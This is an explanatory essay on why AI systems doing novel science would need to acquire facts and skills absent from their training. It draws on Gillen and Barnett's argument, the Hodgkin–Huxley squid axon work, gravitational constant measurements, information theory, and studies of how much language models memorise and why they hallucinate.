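# Why novel scientific work requires AI systems to learn facts and skills their training did not supply

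## What is the claim, and what does it assume about how AI systems learn?

Large language models, the programs behind most current AI assistants, get their abilities from training on very large amounts of existing text. Scientific research aims at results that no existing text contains. A system that does research by itself must therefore learn facts and methods after its developers have finished training it. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett make this argument most fully in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), as one step in a longer case that AI systems able to do major science would be dangerous. Both were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but wrote in their own names.

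The claim can be read as close to a truism or as a contestable thesis about how AI systems have to work. The reading depends on what "learning" means for a program that normally stops changing once people start to use it, so this section begins with how training works.

### Where a language model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In the first and most expensive stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network text and have it predict each next fragment. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, reports that this stage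 uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A statement that appears in many documents, such as the value of the electron's charge, leaves a trace in the weights because the trace helps the network predict those documents. Developers do not enter the fact by hand, and no one can read off a list of what the model holds.

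In post-training, the next stage, developers may train the model further on chosen examples, such as radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. The scores can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training can improve a skill without giving the model any new documents to learn from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, post-training and extra computation at the time of use have together accounted for a growing share of the progress since January 2025.

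After training stops, the weights stay the same for every user and every question until the developer releases a new version. The training data includes nothing published after a date called the training cutoff, so a model with a March cutoff contains nothing from a paper that appeared in April.

### How new information reaches a finished model

A document that a user pastes in enters the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. The model's weights do not change, but its calculations include the new text, so it can use an operating manual published yesterday. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a window of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a 300-page book, and notes that a few worked examples in the window can be enough for a model to pick up an unfamiliar notation or coding convention. Researchers call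 this in-context learning. Its weakness, according to the essay, is that "there is no pathway from context to weights", so the model keeps none of what it learned after the session ends.

Developers can also give a model tools. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It issues a command, such as a web search or a program to run, receives the result and issues the next command. If the tool is a laboratory instrument, the result could be a measurement that nobody has made before. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them days later, so the information is still available after a session ends. But search results, measurements and notes all reach the model as text in the context window, where they share limited space.

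Fine-tuning instead changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new material. Developers keep released systems up to date without repeating pretraining by fine-tuning them repeatedly and giving them access to databases of recent facts. But training on new material can damage what the model has already learned. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as a loss of proficiency on old tasks in exchange for new ones. Researchers first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it is no less of a problem in modern language models.

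AI models normally still have fixed weights and a training cutoff, but researchers are trying to let them update their weights after training. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, proposed a scheduled offline phase in which a model takes no input and moves what it picked up during use into lasting weights. Google publicised the method in October 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes it as a design that may or may not ship. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November 2026 preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. After the best edit, its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The newspaper found no independent replication, and every session started from the original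 weights, so the gains did not build on each other.

### What counts as novel science

Gillen and Barnett have very large projects in mind. Their two standard examples are the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce the atomic bomb, and a cure for cancer, on which thousands of people have already spent decades. They also list the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project and the development of quantum mechanics. They count an AI system as "doing" such science if it replaces human researchers or at least speeds them up dramatically. They calculate that at a thirtyfold speed-up, the system would be doing 97% of the work.

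Gillen and Barnett argue that novel scientific projects are hard because we can state the goal but don't know how to reach it. For example, a cure for cancer would remove every cancer cell and leave the patient otherwise unharmed, but no one knows a sequence of steps that achieves this, and only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences would. The obstacles are hard to foresee and differ from one another. Many steps also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which limits how much extra workers can shorten the job. Novelty comes in degrees, and Gillen and Barnett offer only an intuitive scale for it, from copying training data, through finding Go strategies that nobody had played, to inventing special relativity from scratch.

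Unlike a problem in novel research, an exam question has an answer that somebody already knows, and the examiner has made sure that a well-prepared candidate can reach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction. Using evidence from before December 2025, it listed graduate-level, exam-style science problems among the things AI systems could do, and problems that call for novel insight among the things they could not. The second entry can't be assumed to hold for later systems. But a high exam score, whether from that time or later, is weak evidence of how a system will cope when it needs a fact that nobody has established yet.

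The argument depends on the scale of the work, and most published research is far smaller than the Manhattan Project. A system might well complete an afternoon's work with the knowledge and skills it already has, but it is hard to believe that it could do the equivalent of many years of work without needing any that it lacks.

### The argument in five premises

Section 3 of Gillen and Barnett's text contains the argument about learning. Set out in order, it runs:

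1. Large-scale novel science calls for facts and skills that the system's training did not include. Some of these already exist in books or in people's practice. Others nobody has yet discovered or invented.
2. What the training did not include is not, at the outset, stored in the weights.
3. The system must therefore be able to notice that it lacks something and act to get it, for example by looking up a physical constant, planning an experiment to measure it, reading a machine's manual, or working out a new method.
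4. A person could direct every such step, but only with a good grasp of both the problem and the system's gaps, and this would hold the work to something near human speed.
5. A system that does such science much faster than people do will therefore mostly direct its own learning.

Premise 1 is almost true by definition, since a project in which every fact was on record and every method was familiar would not be novel in the relevant sense. As an example of a new skill, Gillen and Barnett cite the Monte Carlo method, a way of calculating by random sampling that scientists invented during the Manhattan Project.

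The second premise needs more care, because a model can often work out things that it never read. In a footnote, Gillen and Barnett count information as "stored in the weights" only if the program represents it explicitly, in a form that is easy to decode. By this definition, a theorem that a model could prove after long calculation from axioms it holds is not stored, and proving it counts as learning. They accept that consequence. One of their examples is the integral, which Newton and Leibniz used in the seventeenth century but Riemann defined rigorously only in the nineteenth, with the help of the theory of limits. That took no new observations of the world, but mathematicians had to build one tool before they could build the next. The premise is therefore easier to defend than it looks, but also more modest. It may hold even when a trained model is well equipped to tackle a new problem,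 as long as the answer takes more than recall.

Premises 4 and 5 rest on a judgement about speed, which Gillen and Barnett present as a trade-off. They grant that for some tasks it is fine to leave the decisions about learning to a person.

### The squid axon

Gillen and Barnett's main example from experimental science is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, the physiologists who explained how nerve cells fire. They cover it in one paragraph. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2024) gives a fuller history, including details relevant to their argument.

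Early in the twentieth century the German physiologist Julius Bernstein proposed that a resting nerve cell holds a voltage across its membrane. He thought that when the cell fires, the membrane briefly lets all ions (electrically charged atoms) through, so the voltage should drop to zero. Testing this properly meant measuring from inside the cell, but the electrodes of the time were so thick that they wrecked any ordinary cell. In 1936 the zoologist John Young pointed physiologists to the squid, which has a nerve fibre, or axon, up to a millimetre across. Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis studied this fibre with electrodes on the outside and found that the membrane's resistance fell about fortyfold during an impulse, as expected from Bernstein's theory.

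Hodgkin met Cole at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1938 and learned his way of preparing the fibre, according to a history page of the Marine Biological Laboratory. A year later, in Plymouth, he and Huxley slid an electrode about a tenth of a millimetre thick down the inside of the fibre. The voltage swung past zero, to as much as 40 or 50 millivolts on the positive side. After the war, Hodgkin and Bernard Katz guessed that the membrane was admitting sodium, because the peak was close to the voltage at which sodium would be in balance. They replaced sodium in the surrounding fluid with a larger ion that presumably could not get through, and the more they replaced, the smaller the overshoot became. By 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley had worked out the full ionic mechanism.

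A fact about squid anatomy made an experiment possible, the experiment contradicted the accepted theory, and the contradiction suggested what to try next. Reading alone would have been a poor substitute for the experiment. Bernstein had seen an overshoot about seventy years before Hodgkin and Huxley, but he suspected an artefact and left it out of his theory. A language model trained on data up to the spring of 1939 would most likely have repeated his prediction that the voltage across the membrane falls only to zero during a nerve impulse.

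The example supports premise 5 less well. Gillen and Barnett say the learning had to be self-directed because each discovery built on the last, but the tip about the squid came from a zoologist, and Cole taught Hodgkin the preparation. The history does show that the learning had to happen in sequence and during the work, whoever chose the steps. It also shows that Hodgkin learned a skill at Woods Hole as well as a fact, since knowing that a fibre is a millimetre wide isn't enough to be able to dissect one.

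### Three readings of "must learn"

The claim that an AI scientist must learn can be read in three ways. The weak reading is that the system needs to know some facts that have to come from outside the model. The middle reading is that it also needs new skills, so that it can carry out methods it could not carry out before. The strong reading is that the model's weights have to change, because reading, searching and note-taking will not suffice, however well organised they are.

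Each reading needs its own evidence. An agent that looks up last month's measurement supports only the weak reading, because it could already search. Support for the middle reading would require a task that a system fails even when given every relevant fact, but completes after instruction or practice. If that practice took place entirely in the context window, the result would count, if anything, against the strong reading. A comparison would support the strong reading if a system with good manuals, tools and notes fell short, but the same system succeeded after further training.

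Further training can put new facts into a model's weights, but this does not show that the facts had to be stored there. In a study reported by Inc. Russia, Georgia Tech researchers invented a world of events dated from 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 football World Cup, so that the answers could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They then trained existing models on artificial news articles and questions about these events. One model, Gemma 3, reached 79.07% accuracy, against 53.73% with a competing method. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, an ordinary database search worked better.

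Gillen and Barnett commit to the weak and middle readings. They never say that the weights must change. They write that new skills will not be in the weights "initially", which leaves open whether the skills ever need to be. They do insist that the system retain what it learns. In an appendix, they imagine an AI research assistant that works in portions, each equal to four hours of human labour. If its operators wiped its memory after every portion, it would spend all of the next one catching up, much as a newcomer to the Manhattan Project could not have become useful in four hours. A good file of notes might or might not be enough to carry over what it learned.

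Behrouz and colleagues come closer to the strong reading. They count it as a defect that what existing models learn in context does not pass into their weights. However, their subject is continual learning in general, and a way to prevent forgetting could be very useful to an AI scientist without being necessary.

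## Which facts can no training set supply?

The physical constant and the machine manual that Gillen and Barnett use as examples can be missing from a model for different reasons. If nobody has measured the constant, no text contains it. The manual already exists, so a developer who obtained it could add it to the next model's training data. The argument that novel science requires learning is strongest for knowledge that even a much better training set would lack.

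### Four kinds of missing fact

Some facts are missing from every training set because nobody has discovered them. In the spring of 1939, no one knew how much the voltage inside a squid axon changes when the axon fires, and today no one can give the gravitational constant to six reliable digits. Collecting more text would not have supplied either number.

Other facts come to light after a model's training cutoff. In April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a new measurement of the gravitational constant after ten years of work. Anyone can look up the result online, but the physicist in charge, Stephan Schlamminger, did not learn it until July 2024, so a model whose training data stop at the end of 2023 cannot contain it.

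A third group of facts has been recorded, but only privately or locally. Schlamminger, for example, worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards an earlier French one, so he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to disguise the data. Abbott subtracted a secret number from the measured weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger agreed not to read it, so for years he worked without the fact he needed most.

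Most private facts are mundane. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the technology-policy scholar Venkatesh Narayanamurti list laboratory notebooks, technical manuals, presentations and logs among the records that outsiders can rarely find. They think no one can estimate how much of this material exists. Companies and university groups often have little reason to share it, since it gives them an advantage over competitors. Researchers also seldom write down what failed. If a laboratory has found that a certain coating always cracks, the finding may survive only in a technician's memory and be partly lost when the technician retires. Other local facts describe the current state of one object, such as the calibration of a balance or the moisture that a powder sample has absorbed since this morning.

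Finally, a fact can be public and still absent from the training data. Dimensions, a database of scientific literature, indexes about 170 million publications. Georgescu and Narayanamurti report that only about 35% are open access, and that the share rises to a little under 50% when they add content from publishers that have public deals with AI companies. That leaves more than 85 million publications that are neither open access nor covered by those deals. The true gap is probably smaller, because copies of paywalled articles circulate on the internet, though whether developers may use them is for the courts to decide.

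Only undiscovered facts are beyond every possible training set. A developer can add last year's results, and even a private notebook if its owner agrees. But the moisture in a powder sample is nearly as far out of reach as an undiscovered fact, because the sample will have changed by the time the model is ready. (A model can also lack a fact that was in its training data, if the weights stored it badly, but that is a fault of storage.)

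### Why more processing does not help

However capable a system is, there is a limit to how much it can learn about a missing fact from the data it already has. Information theory expresses this limit in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The mutual information between an unknown quantity X and a body of data D, written I(X; D), is the average number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about X.

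Let Y be anything that a system computes from D. It could be the trained weights, a one-line answer or a thousand pages of reasoning. If X can influence Y only by way of D, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; D).

This is the data processing inequality. The result of processing data cannot contain more information about X than the data did. If X is independent of the data, the right-hand side is zero, and since mutual information is never negative, the left-hand side is zero too. Using random numbers drawn without reference to X does not change this.

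A constant of nature is independent of the training data if a perfect reasoner would assign the same probability to each value the constant might have before and after reading the data. The data then contain no information about the constant. The term can apply to a constant, which does not vary, because it describes what the reasoner could conclude from the data.

Abbott's envelope worked for the same reason. He chose his number without reference to the true result, so no analysis of the disguised data could have separated the two. Schlamminger could have guessed the number from the earlier literature. If he had assumed that the French measurement was right and worked backwards, he would have expected a large negative number. When he opened the envelope at a conference, the number was large and negative, but too large for his result to match the French one, so that guess would have been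 wrong about its size.

### The cost of a few more digits

Training data usually narrow the range of values a quantity could have without determining it exactly. Suppose the known evidence places a constant between 1 and 2, with every value equally likely, and an engineer needs it to within ±0.0001. An acceptable answer covers an interval 0.0002 wide, and the range contains 1/0.0002 = 5,000 such intervals. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits, of information. A system that guesses will be right about once in 5,000 attempts. If it finds an overlooked article that places the constant between 1.4 and 1.5, it gains 3.3 bits and still needs 9. Once the system has used everything on record, it can get the remaining bits only from measurement.

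Measurements have random errors, and averaging reduces them slowly. If a single reading has a standard error of s (roughly, the typical size of its random error), the average of n independent readings has a standard error of s/√n. With an instrument whose standard error is 0.01, reducing the error to 0.0001 takes (0.01/0.0001)² = 10,000 readings. With one whose standard error is 0.001, it takes 100. In both cases, the true value lies within 0.0001 of the average only about 68% of the time, and raising this to 95% takes roughly four times as many readings.

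The first reading is by far the most informative. With the coarser instrument, it narrows the range from 1 to about 0.02, supplying 5.6 of the 12.3 bits, and the other 9,999 readings supply the remaining 6.6. At one reading a minute, those 9,999 would take almost a week, while the finer instrument's 100 readings would take less than two hours. A faster computer would not shorten either wait. A research system would therefore benefit from looking for a better instrument before repeating measurements.

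The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the instrument reads 0.001 too high every time, the average of 10,000 readings will also be 0.001 too high.

### The gravitational constant

The gravitational force between any two masses is the gravitational constant, G, times the product of the masses, divided by the square of the distance between them. No accepted theory gives the value of G. Physicists can often determine one constant from measurements of others, because equations connect them. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the constants, fits 133 pieces of data in a single calculation. But *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) treats the 16 accepted measurements of G separately, because they are "unrelated to any other data".

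Centuries of astronomical records reveal little about the gravitational constant, G, because a planet's orbit depends on G multiplied by the mass of the Sun. If G were twice as large and every mass half as large, the planets would move exactly as they do now. Physicists can separate G from mass by measuring the pull of an object whose mass they already know, as Henry Cavendish did with lead balls in 1798. They can also use cosmological data. IUPAP (2025), the international union of physicists, describes a study that combined the afterglow of the Big Bang, the large-scale distribution of galaxies and the formation of the first atomic nuclei. These data agree with the standard value of G to within about 2%. NIST's page *Newtonian constant of gravitation* gives the recommended laboratory value as (6.67430 ± 0.00015) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², a standard uncertainty of 22 parts per million. This is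 about 900 times more precise than the cosmological result, so laboratory measurements supply nearly ten bits of information about G that the cosmological data lack.

The next few bits are very hard to get. Recent measurements of G differ by about one part in 10,000, which is more than their stated errors can explain. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculated that if the stated errors were correct, the scatter among the 16 accepted values would arise by chance less than once in 10³² trials. CODATA therefore multiplies all the stated uncertainties by 3.9. Physicists know the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism about 100,000 times more precisely than G, according to Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*.

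Schlamminger's team tried to resolve the disagreement by repeating an experiment that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures had done in France. Four metal cylinders stand on a rotating carousel. Inside it, four smaller masses rest on a disc that hangs from a metal ribbon about as thick as a human hair. The outer masses attract the inner ones, which twists the ribbon. In "free" mode the team let the disc turn and measured the angle. In "servo" mode they applied a voltage to hold the disc still, and calculated the gravitational pull from the voltage. They did this with copper masses and then with sapphire. Their value for G is 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 0.0235% below the French result and almost three standard uncertainties below the recommended value. The abstract in NIST's online record of Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with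 the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, gives a different figure, 6.67366 × 10⁻¹¹, perhaps from an earlier draft, so even a system that only has to look up the result could get it wrong.

The experiment's own results do not agree well with each other either. Kumar lists four values, from 6.672637 for sapphire in servo mode to 6.674021 for copper in free mode, and finds them about 2.9 times more scattered than their stated uncertainties allow. He also compared the twisting forces the team measured in the two modes and found that the free-mode force was larger in all four matched pairs, by about 1.9 piconewton metres each time. That is roughly 61 parts per million of the force on the copper masses and 137 parts per million of the much weaker force on the sapphire. A calibration error would normally shift both forces by the same proportion, which fits the data much worse. Kumar's paper is a single-author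 preprint and rests on four differences, so the offset may have another explanation. But if it is real, more readings of the same kind would never have averaged it away. The missing fact would then be about this particular balance, and the team would have to find it before they could learn more about gravity.

CODATA will accept new data for its next set of recommended values until 31 December 2026 and plans to publish the values in early 2027, according to its *Mission and objectives*. If the value of the gravitational constant changes, a model trained before then will keep giving the old one, 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², unless someone supplies the new one.

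### Undiscovered or merely uncomputed?

Kumar found a pattern by calculation from figures in published tables, without measuring anything himself. Nobody had known of the pattern before, but the published figures already implied it, so the information argument does not apply to facts of this sort.

A fact is *undiscovered*, relative to a body of data and accepted theory, if at least two answers would be consistent with all of it. The next reliable digit of the gravitational constant G is an example. A fact is *uncomputed* if only one answer is consistent but nobody has worked it out, as with an uncalculated digit of π. In the mathematics of the last few paragraphs, an uncomputed fact is missing zero bits, because a reasoner with unlimited time could derive it from the existing data and theory.

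*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that standard information theory is a poor guide to learning because it assumes observers who can compute anything, and no real system has unlimited time. The paper proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. On this measure, computation can create information. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, the standard result that no fixed procedure can add information, because that result concerns what an ideal reasoner could learn from the data, while the proposed measure concerns what a real one can.

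Computation can replace some measurements. One way to find the mass of the electron uses a carbon atom that has lost all but one of its electrons. Physicists put this ion in a magnetic field and measure the ratio of two frequencies, one for the electron's spin and one for the ion's circular motion. To get the mass from this ratio, they also need the g-factor, which describes how strongly the bound electron responds to the field, and they calculate it from theory. CODATA used the same measured ratios in 2018 and 2022, but theorists improved the calculation in between, and the recommended mass became more precise.

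Calculated values can still be wrong or rest on an incomplete theory. In the 2022 CODATA adjustment, the theoretical and measured values for the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, differed by 4.2 standard deviations. CODATA left out the theoretical value, partly because unknown particles might contribute to the muon's magnetism. An AI system that relied on the calculation would have had a precise number but could not have determined from theory alone whether it was correct.

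A system can also predict unmeasured facts from patterns, without deriving them from first principles. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for protein structure, was a major success of this kind. Determining one structure by crystallography can take months and cost thousands of dollars (Duraisamy, 2025, *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*). AlphaFold learned from experimentally determined structures and predicts many others well enough to be useful. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the new structures are related to the old ones through shared physics and, in many cases, shared ancestry. The training data may be much less informative about a protein with no known relatives, which makes the prediction less certain.

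An AI scientist may be able to calculate something that nobody has measured, rather than measure it. The calculation would still count as learning in Gillen and Barnett's sense, but it would require computing time and good methods, and perhaps no laboratory.

The boundary is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. The laws of quantum mechanics may well determine the strength of a new alloy, yet calculating it exactly could take longer than melting the metals and testing a bar. Duraisamy cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the outcome of some processes can be found only by running every step. He also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and concludes that no purely computational system could discover all truths about nature. The theorems add little to the case for experiments, because they concern statements that a formal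 system can express but not prove, and measuring a constant or testing an alloy does not supply the missing proofs. A more direct reason for experiments is that the theory is compatible with different values of G.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to think that nobody can have new knowledge in advance. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he tried to refute the idea that history follows predictable laws. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who could state next year's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history insofar as it depends on discoveries.

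Popper's argument implies that no text written before a discovery can contain it as established knowledge. The discovery may still be within reach of a system that has read those texts. A mathematician who proves a theorem next year may use only axioms and lemmas that are already in print. Nobody knows the theorem today, but a fast enough reasoner could prove it this afternoon. This is consistent with Popper's argument, under which the reasoner would be making the discovery early rather than predicting it.

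Popper also applied a version of his argument to machines, claiming that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, because it would have to finish the calculation before it had finished it. This version covers uncomputed facts, but the limit applies only to a machine predicting itself. A second, faster machine could compute the result first. Greater speed would not help a machine learn an undiscovered fact, such as the number in Abbott's envelope.

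Popper's argument covers both facts that existing data determine and facts that they do not, in the sense that nobody knows either kind yet, but it does not show that both kinds require new observations. It also allows partial predictions. For example, CODATA can announce when it will publish its next value of G, and a physicist can be fairly confident that the value will begin with 6.67. The case for measurement has to rest on the information argument, which distinguishes between the two kinds of fact.

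### Causes and experiments

Some questions remain open however much data researchers collect, because the data are of the wrong type. Duraisamy draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning: association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what happens if somebody changes something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had been different). Data about association can leave a question about intervention unanswered.

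Suppose a biologist observes a large population of cells, half of which contain a lot of a certain protein. Within a day, 80% of the high-protein cells divide, compared with 20% of the rest. The protein might make cells divide. Or a growth signal might reach half the cells, raising their protein level and triggering division, while the protein itself has no effect on division. Both explanations predict the same percentages, so watching a million more cells would not help the biologist choose between them.

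Now the biologist raises the protein level artificially in cells picked at random. If the protein drives division, 80% of them should divide. If the growth signal drives it, 50% should divide, because half of the chosen cells have the signal and divide at a rate of 80%, while the other half lack it and divide at a rate of 20%. Picking the cells at random breaks the link between the protein and the signal, so a modest experiment can show which one drives division, which no amount of observation could do.

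Observation can sometimes help. If the biologist could also measure the growth signal, she could compare cells that have the same signal but different amounts of protein, provided that such cells occur. Sometimes nature or an accident also changes one factor more or less at random. But these methods need extra assumptions that the data may not be able to confirm, for instance that no second hidden signal is at work.

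Duraisamy goes further and claims that scaling up AI models is "fundamentally limited to learning correlational structures". This is too strong for models trained on scientific text, because journals are full of reports of interventions. A model can learn from Hodgkin and Katz's paper, for example, what the intervention in their sodium experiment did without repeating it. Duraisamy's own historical example is more persuasive. Michael Faraday found by experiment that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current. A physicist could now derive the effect from Maxwell's equations, but they did not exist then. A model trained on everything in print before Faraday's experiments would have had neither the theory nor a report of the intervention.

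## How reliably do a model's weights hold the facts that were in its training data?

A model can fail to recall a fact that appeared in its training data. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict text, and the ability to answer questions about that text is a by-product. How well a model retains a fact depends on how often the training data states it, in how many wordings and in which order, and on whether other documents contradict it.

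### Repetition and rewording

A network predicts the next word mostly from patterns, such as spelling, grammar and the usual structure of a biography. These patterns recur in millions of documents, so training repeatedly pushes the weights in the same direction. An arbitrary fact, such as an obscure chemist's date of birth, can't be inferred from her name, so the network can learn it only from text that states it. If one document states it once, training makes one small adjustment to the weights, which later training on other text may undo.

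Repeating a text in training does not ensure that a model can answer questions about the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* by training small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one six-sentence biography each. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, plus a place of work that followed from the employer. The models memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where a detail came next, they predicted the first piece of that detail more than 99% of the time. But after fine-tuning on questions and answers about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half with an average accuracy of only 9.7%. A model more than five times as large, which had seen every biography 1,350 times, also failed. When each person had five biographies,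 with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the network's internal state just after the person's name. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time. The network had linked the employer to the sentences that always came before it, such as those giving the birth date and the university, rather than to the name. A question about the employer supplies only the name, which isn't enough for the network to recall the answer. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read nearly every detail just after the name.

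In the same experiments, when Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for some people and just one for others, accuracy also rose for the people with one. A commercial model is trained on text that describes many people and substances in many wordings, so its recall of facts that appeared only once may be better than the 9.7% figure suggests.

### Facts that appear only once

A model would make some errors even if it remembered everything it had read. In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

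*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on errors of this kind for base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. The proof assumes that every question has one correct answer, drawn at random from equally likely candidates and independently of every other question. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and states each fact in one fixed way, and that users ask each question about as often as the text raises it.

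Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that answer a question the data answer only once. Let E be the smallest number of wrong candidates for any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to all answers with a model probability above 1/E and those answers' actual share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because if the model's probabilities for these answers were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them could lower its prediction error.

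For birthdays, E is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the data concern people whose birthday appears only once. With 100 million statements, the third term is about 0.015, and a model with δ near zero must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118, and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%. The bound is therefore usually summarized as saying that if a fifth of the facts appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of questions wrong, but this holds only for a large data set.

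The theorem uses the facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many facts the data left out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It does not require the model to make errors on the facts it saw once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, many birthdays that appear only once are a sign that many others never appeared. A model with a perfect memory for its training data would still have to guess those missing birthdays, and would get nearly all of them wrong. The bound therefore covers errors caused by gaps in the data, and any failure to store facts that the data did contain would cause additional errors.

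Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, though it is badly calibrated in their sense. Post-training can make a model behave more like this program, although the usual ways of grading models reward guessing.

The assumption of arbitrary facts also limits where the bound applies. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gives an earlier version of the bound, Kalai and Santosh Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with article titles. Other documents cite most articles repeatedly, so few titles appear only once, and statistics alone do not force a model to invent references. That repetition does not extend to a number in the fourth table of one of those articles. According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of the 2023 bound also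 becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough compared with the number of statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala avoided this dependence on corpus size by assuming more about how probable the individual facts are.

### How much fits into the weights

If the weights had too little room, a model would lose facts however often it read them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much the weights can hold. They again used invented biographies, because the information in random facts is easy to calculate exactly. In their set, the birth date has 67,200 possible values, the birth city 200, the university 300, the subject 100, the employer 263 and the pronoun two. Multiplying these numbers and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name.

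Researchers trained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights and used their prediction errors to estimate how many bits each had stored. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the models stored at most about 2 bits per weight, largely regardless of their depth, width or design. With 100 presentations, the peak was about 1 bit per weight. A presentation can repeat the same text or reword the same fact.

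Real training data also contain a lot of text that isn't worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li simulated this by drawing seven-eighths of the training text from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared very rarely. With 100 exposures to the useful material, the model stored about 20 times less of it than without this junk. With 1,000 exposures, it came within a factor of 1.3 of the amount stored with 100 exposures and no junk. Highly repetitive junk did no harm. Adding a marker to the start of each useful text, comparable to a website's name, cut the loss at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold, because the models learned which sources were informative.

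Applied to a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, these ratios give the following:

| How training presents the biographies | Bits per weight | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 294 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 147 million |
| 1,000 exposures, seven-eighths junk | about 0.8 | 113 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 7 million |

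The first row amounts to 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this exceeds the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, which they put at 20.5 billion words. So the model has plenty of room, but enough repetition is harder to supply. One of their sample biographies is 54 words long, so describing each of the 294 million people once would take about 16 billion words. To fill the model at the measured rate, developers would need 1,000 times as much text, or 16 trillion words, all about the same people.

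Well-known facts are easily repeated that often. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia may present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through a large crawl of the web a million times. But if a reaction rate appears in one paper and two follow-ups, four passes through the training data would expose the model to it only 12 times. The experiments did not measure storage at so few exposures, but storage fell between 1,000 and 100 exposures, and fell much more steeply when the training data included junk, which suggests that a model of this size would store little of it.

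Other researchers have reached different estimates of capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights on data sets of increasing size and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight for uniformly random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows their approach with random labels and a family of small networks, and reports about 0.8 bits per weight. That paper presents its figure as the amount the networks stored, not as the most they could store. The estimates differ by a factor of more than four, perhaps because the material and the training differ, but in all of them capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, a 7-billion-weight model has room for more than 5 billion bits.

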